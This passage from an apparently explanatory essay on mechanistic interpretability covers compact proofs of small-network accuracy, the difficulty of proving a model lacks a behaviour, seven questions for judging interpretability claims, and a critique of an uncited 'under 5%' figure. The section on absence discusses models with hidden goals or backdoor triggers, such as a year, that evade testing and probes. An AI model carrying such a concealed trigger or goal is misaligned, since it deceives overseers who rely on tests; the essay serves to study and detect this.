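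Neurons also differ in importance, so five unexplained neurons out of 50 might supply 1% of the preference for an answer or most of it. They can also be redundant. In Yavuz's experiments, a few neurons could often have the same effect as twelve, so an explanation might miss several and still predict the answer correctly. It might then fail on another input, where the neurons it missed matter more.

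Even with all 50 labelled, someone would still have to work out how they combine.

### What a proof would take

Very small networks allow a stricter test than any of these scores. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned explanations of a network into mathematical proofs that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. They trained transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs to find the largest number in a short list.

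There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers below 64. Running the model on all of them would prove its accuracy but would not explain how it works. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to avoid checking every list separately. If the attention head attends to the largest number and copies it to the output, one argument can cover many lists at once. Where the explanation leaves part of the weights undescribed, the proof has to assume that this part reduces accuracy as much as it could.

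A vague explanation therefore leads to a long proof or a poor guarantee. Errors in a proof can't cancel out as they can in an average. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, on models trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer that combine two reorderings of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. For 45% of the networks they trained, they used their explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. Earlier published explanations of the same kind of network were plausible but gave no useful guarantee of accuracy on their own.

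Nobody appears to have published a proof of this kind for a production model. Checking every input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. The shortcut also gets harder at this scale. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is small, patternless errors that accumulate through the proof. If the worst-case error only doubled at each layer, it would grow by a factor of nearly 10²⁹ over GPT-3's 96 layers, and the guarantee would be worthless.

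### Why absence is harder to show

Finding a bad behaviour takes one example. Showing that a model lacks it means covering every input, including ones that nobody has thought of.

Testing can only put a statistical limit on how often a model misbehaves. If a model behaves well in a million randomly chosen conversations, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than three in a million. For a service with a billion conversations a day, that still allows up to 3,000 cases daily. The limit holds only for conversations like those in the test, which may never include a trigger for misbehaviour, such as the year 2024.

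A guarantee of average accuracy isn't enough either. Even if someone proved that the number-picking transformer is right 99.9% of the time, it could still fail on about 16,800 lists that the proof wouldn't identify. Developers who worry about a hidden goal care about exceptions like these.

Looking inside the model could help, because a trigger may leave traces in the weights even if no test activates it. But a search for a feature or circuit can rule out a behaviour only if it would have found everything that could produce that behaviour. Missing features, the error term and alternative circuits all make this hard to establish. Narrower claims are more realistic, such as "none of these probes detected the behaviour on this set of inputs", reported with how often the same probes detect the behaviour when someone has planted it.

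### Seven questions to ask

Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and cite recent calls for such claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Readers can assess much of a claim without rerunning any experiments by asking the questions below. Their order matters because an impressive answer to a later question means little if the earlier ones are unanswered.

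1. Which model is it? The claim should name the version and, for a company's own model, whether customers used that version or an earlier snapshot.
2. What is the percentage a share of? It could be neurons, features, variance in activations, prediction quality, prompts or answers. A figure for one layer isn't a figure for the model.
3. Which inputs does it cover? Prompts that researchers picked because the method works on them will give a higher figure than a random sample of what users ask. It also helps to know whether anyone searched for inputs on which the explanation fails.
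4. What is the baseline? A score needs a stated zero point, as with loss recovered. If the claim is about usefulness, the comparison should include a simple probe or a well-written prompt.
5. What is the null model? The same method should score badly where there is nothing to find. For features, that means a network with random weights. For a group of neurons, it means both random neurons and the same neurons with activations from another input.
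6. What did the researchers predict in advance? An explanation written after the result can nearly always accommodate it. The best evidence is a prediction about new inputs or a new intervention that says how large the effect will be as well as its direction.
7. Who has repeated it? Separate people with separately written code are better than a second run by the same team. For a closed model this may be impossible, and then the claim should carry less weight than an equally good one about a model anyone can download.

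Few published papers answer all seven questions well, and most don't claim to. Answers to the first five may be enough to support the claim "we found features that affect this behaviour". The claim "we fully understand this model" needs answers to all seven, and the answer to the third must be every input the model could receive.

### The "under 5%" figure

The claim that researchers understand less than 5% of what frontier models compute has spread. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* repeats it several times without citing a measurement, and its table of assessments and evidence mostly restates the claim as the evidence for it. An older copy, EA Crux Project's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, which dates from January 2026 at the latest, also gives the figure without a source.

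Longterm Wiki contradicts itself on another page, *Interpretability Coverage*, which puts coverage of frontier models at 8–12%, with a median of 10%. On that page's scale, "under 5%" describes the state of the field in 2022 and 2023. The sources listed below the estimate cover feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma, and none of them measures how much of a frontier model anyone understands.

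The wiki's other numbers don't produce the figure either. According to the wiki, researchers have extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet and would need between 100 million and 1 billion. That would put the share anywhere from 3% to 34%. For GPT-4, the wiki's numbers give between 0.2% and 1.6%. The 34 million Claude features also all come from one layer and include the dead features.

The most likely origin of the figure is a guess by a language model. The wiki's creator says that language models write all of its pages, and warns that a percentage without a citation may well be Claude's estimate. No earlier source for the figure is known, although one could exist.

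The table applies the seven questions to the figure, alongside Anthropic's estimate that circuit tracing gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

| Question | "Under 5% of frontier model computations" | "About a quarter of prompts" |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | none named | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Share of what? | "computations", never defined | prompts the team tried to trace |
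| Which inputs? | not stated | prompts the researchers chose themselves |
| Which baseline? | none | none; the researchers judged what was satisfying |
| Which null model? | none | none for the estimate itself |
| Predicted in advance? | nothing | effects of interventions, for individual prompts |
| Who repeated it? | nobody could, because there is no method | others repeated the method on open models, but not the estimate |

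A reader can at least tell what Anthropic's figure refers to and how someone might improve on it. The 5% figure fails the first two questions, so no one can judge whether it is too low or too high without first deciding what to count.
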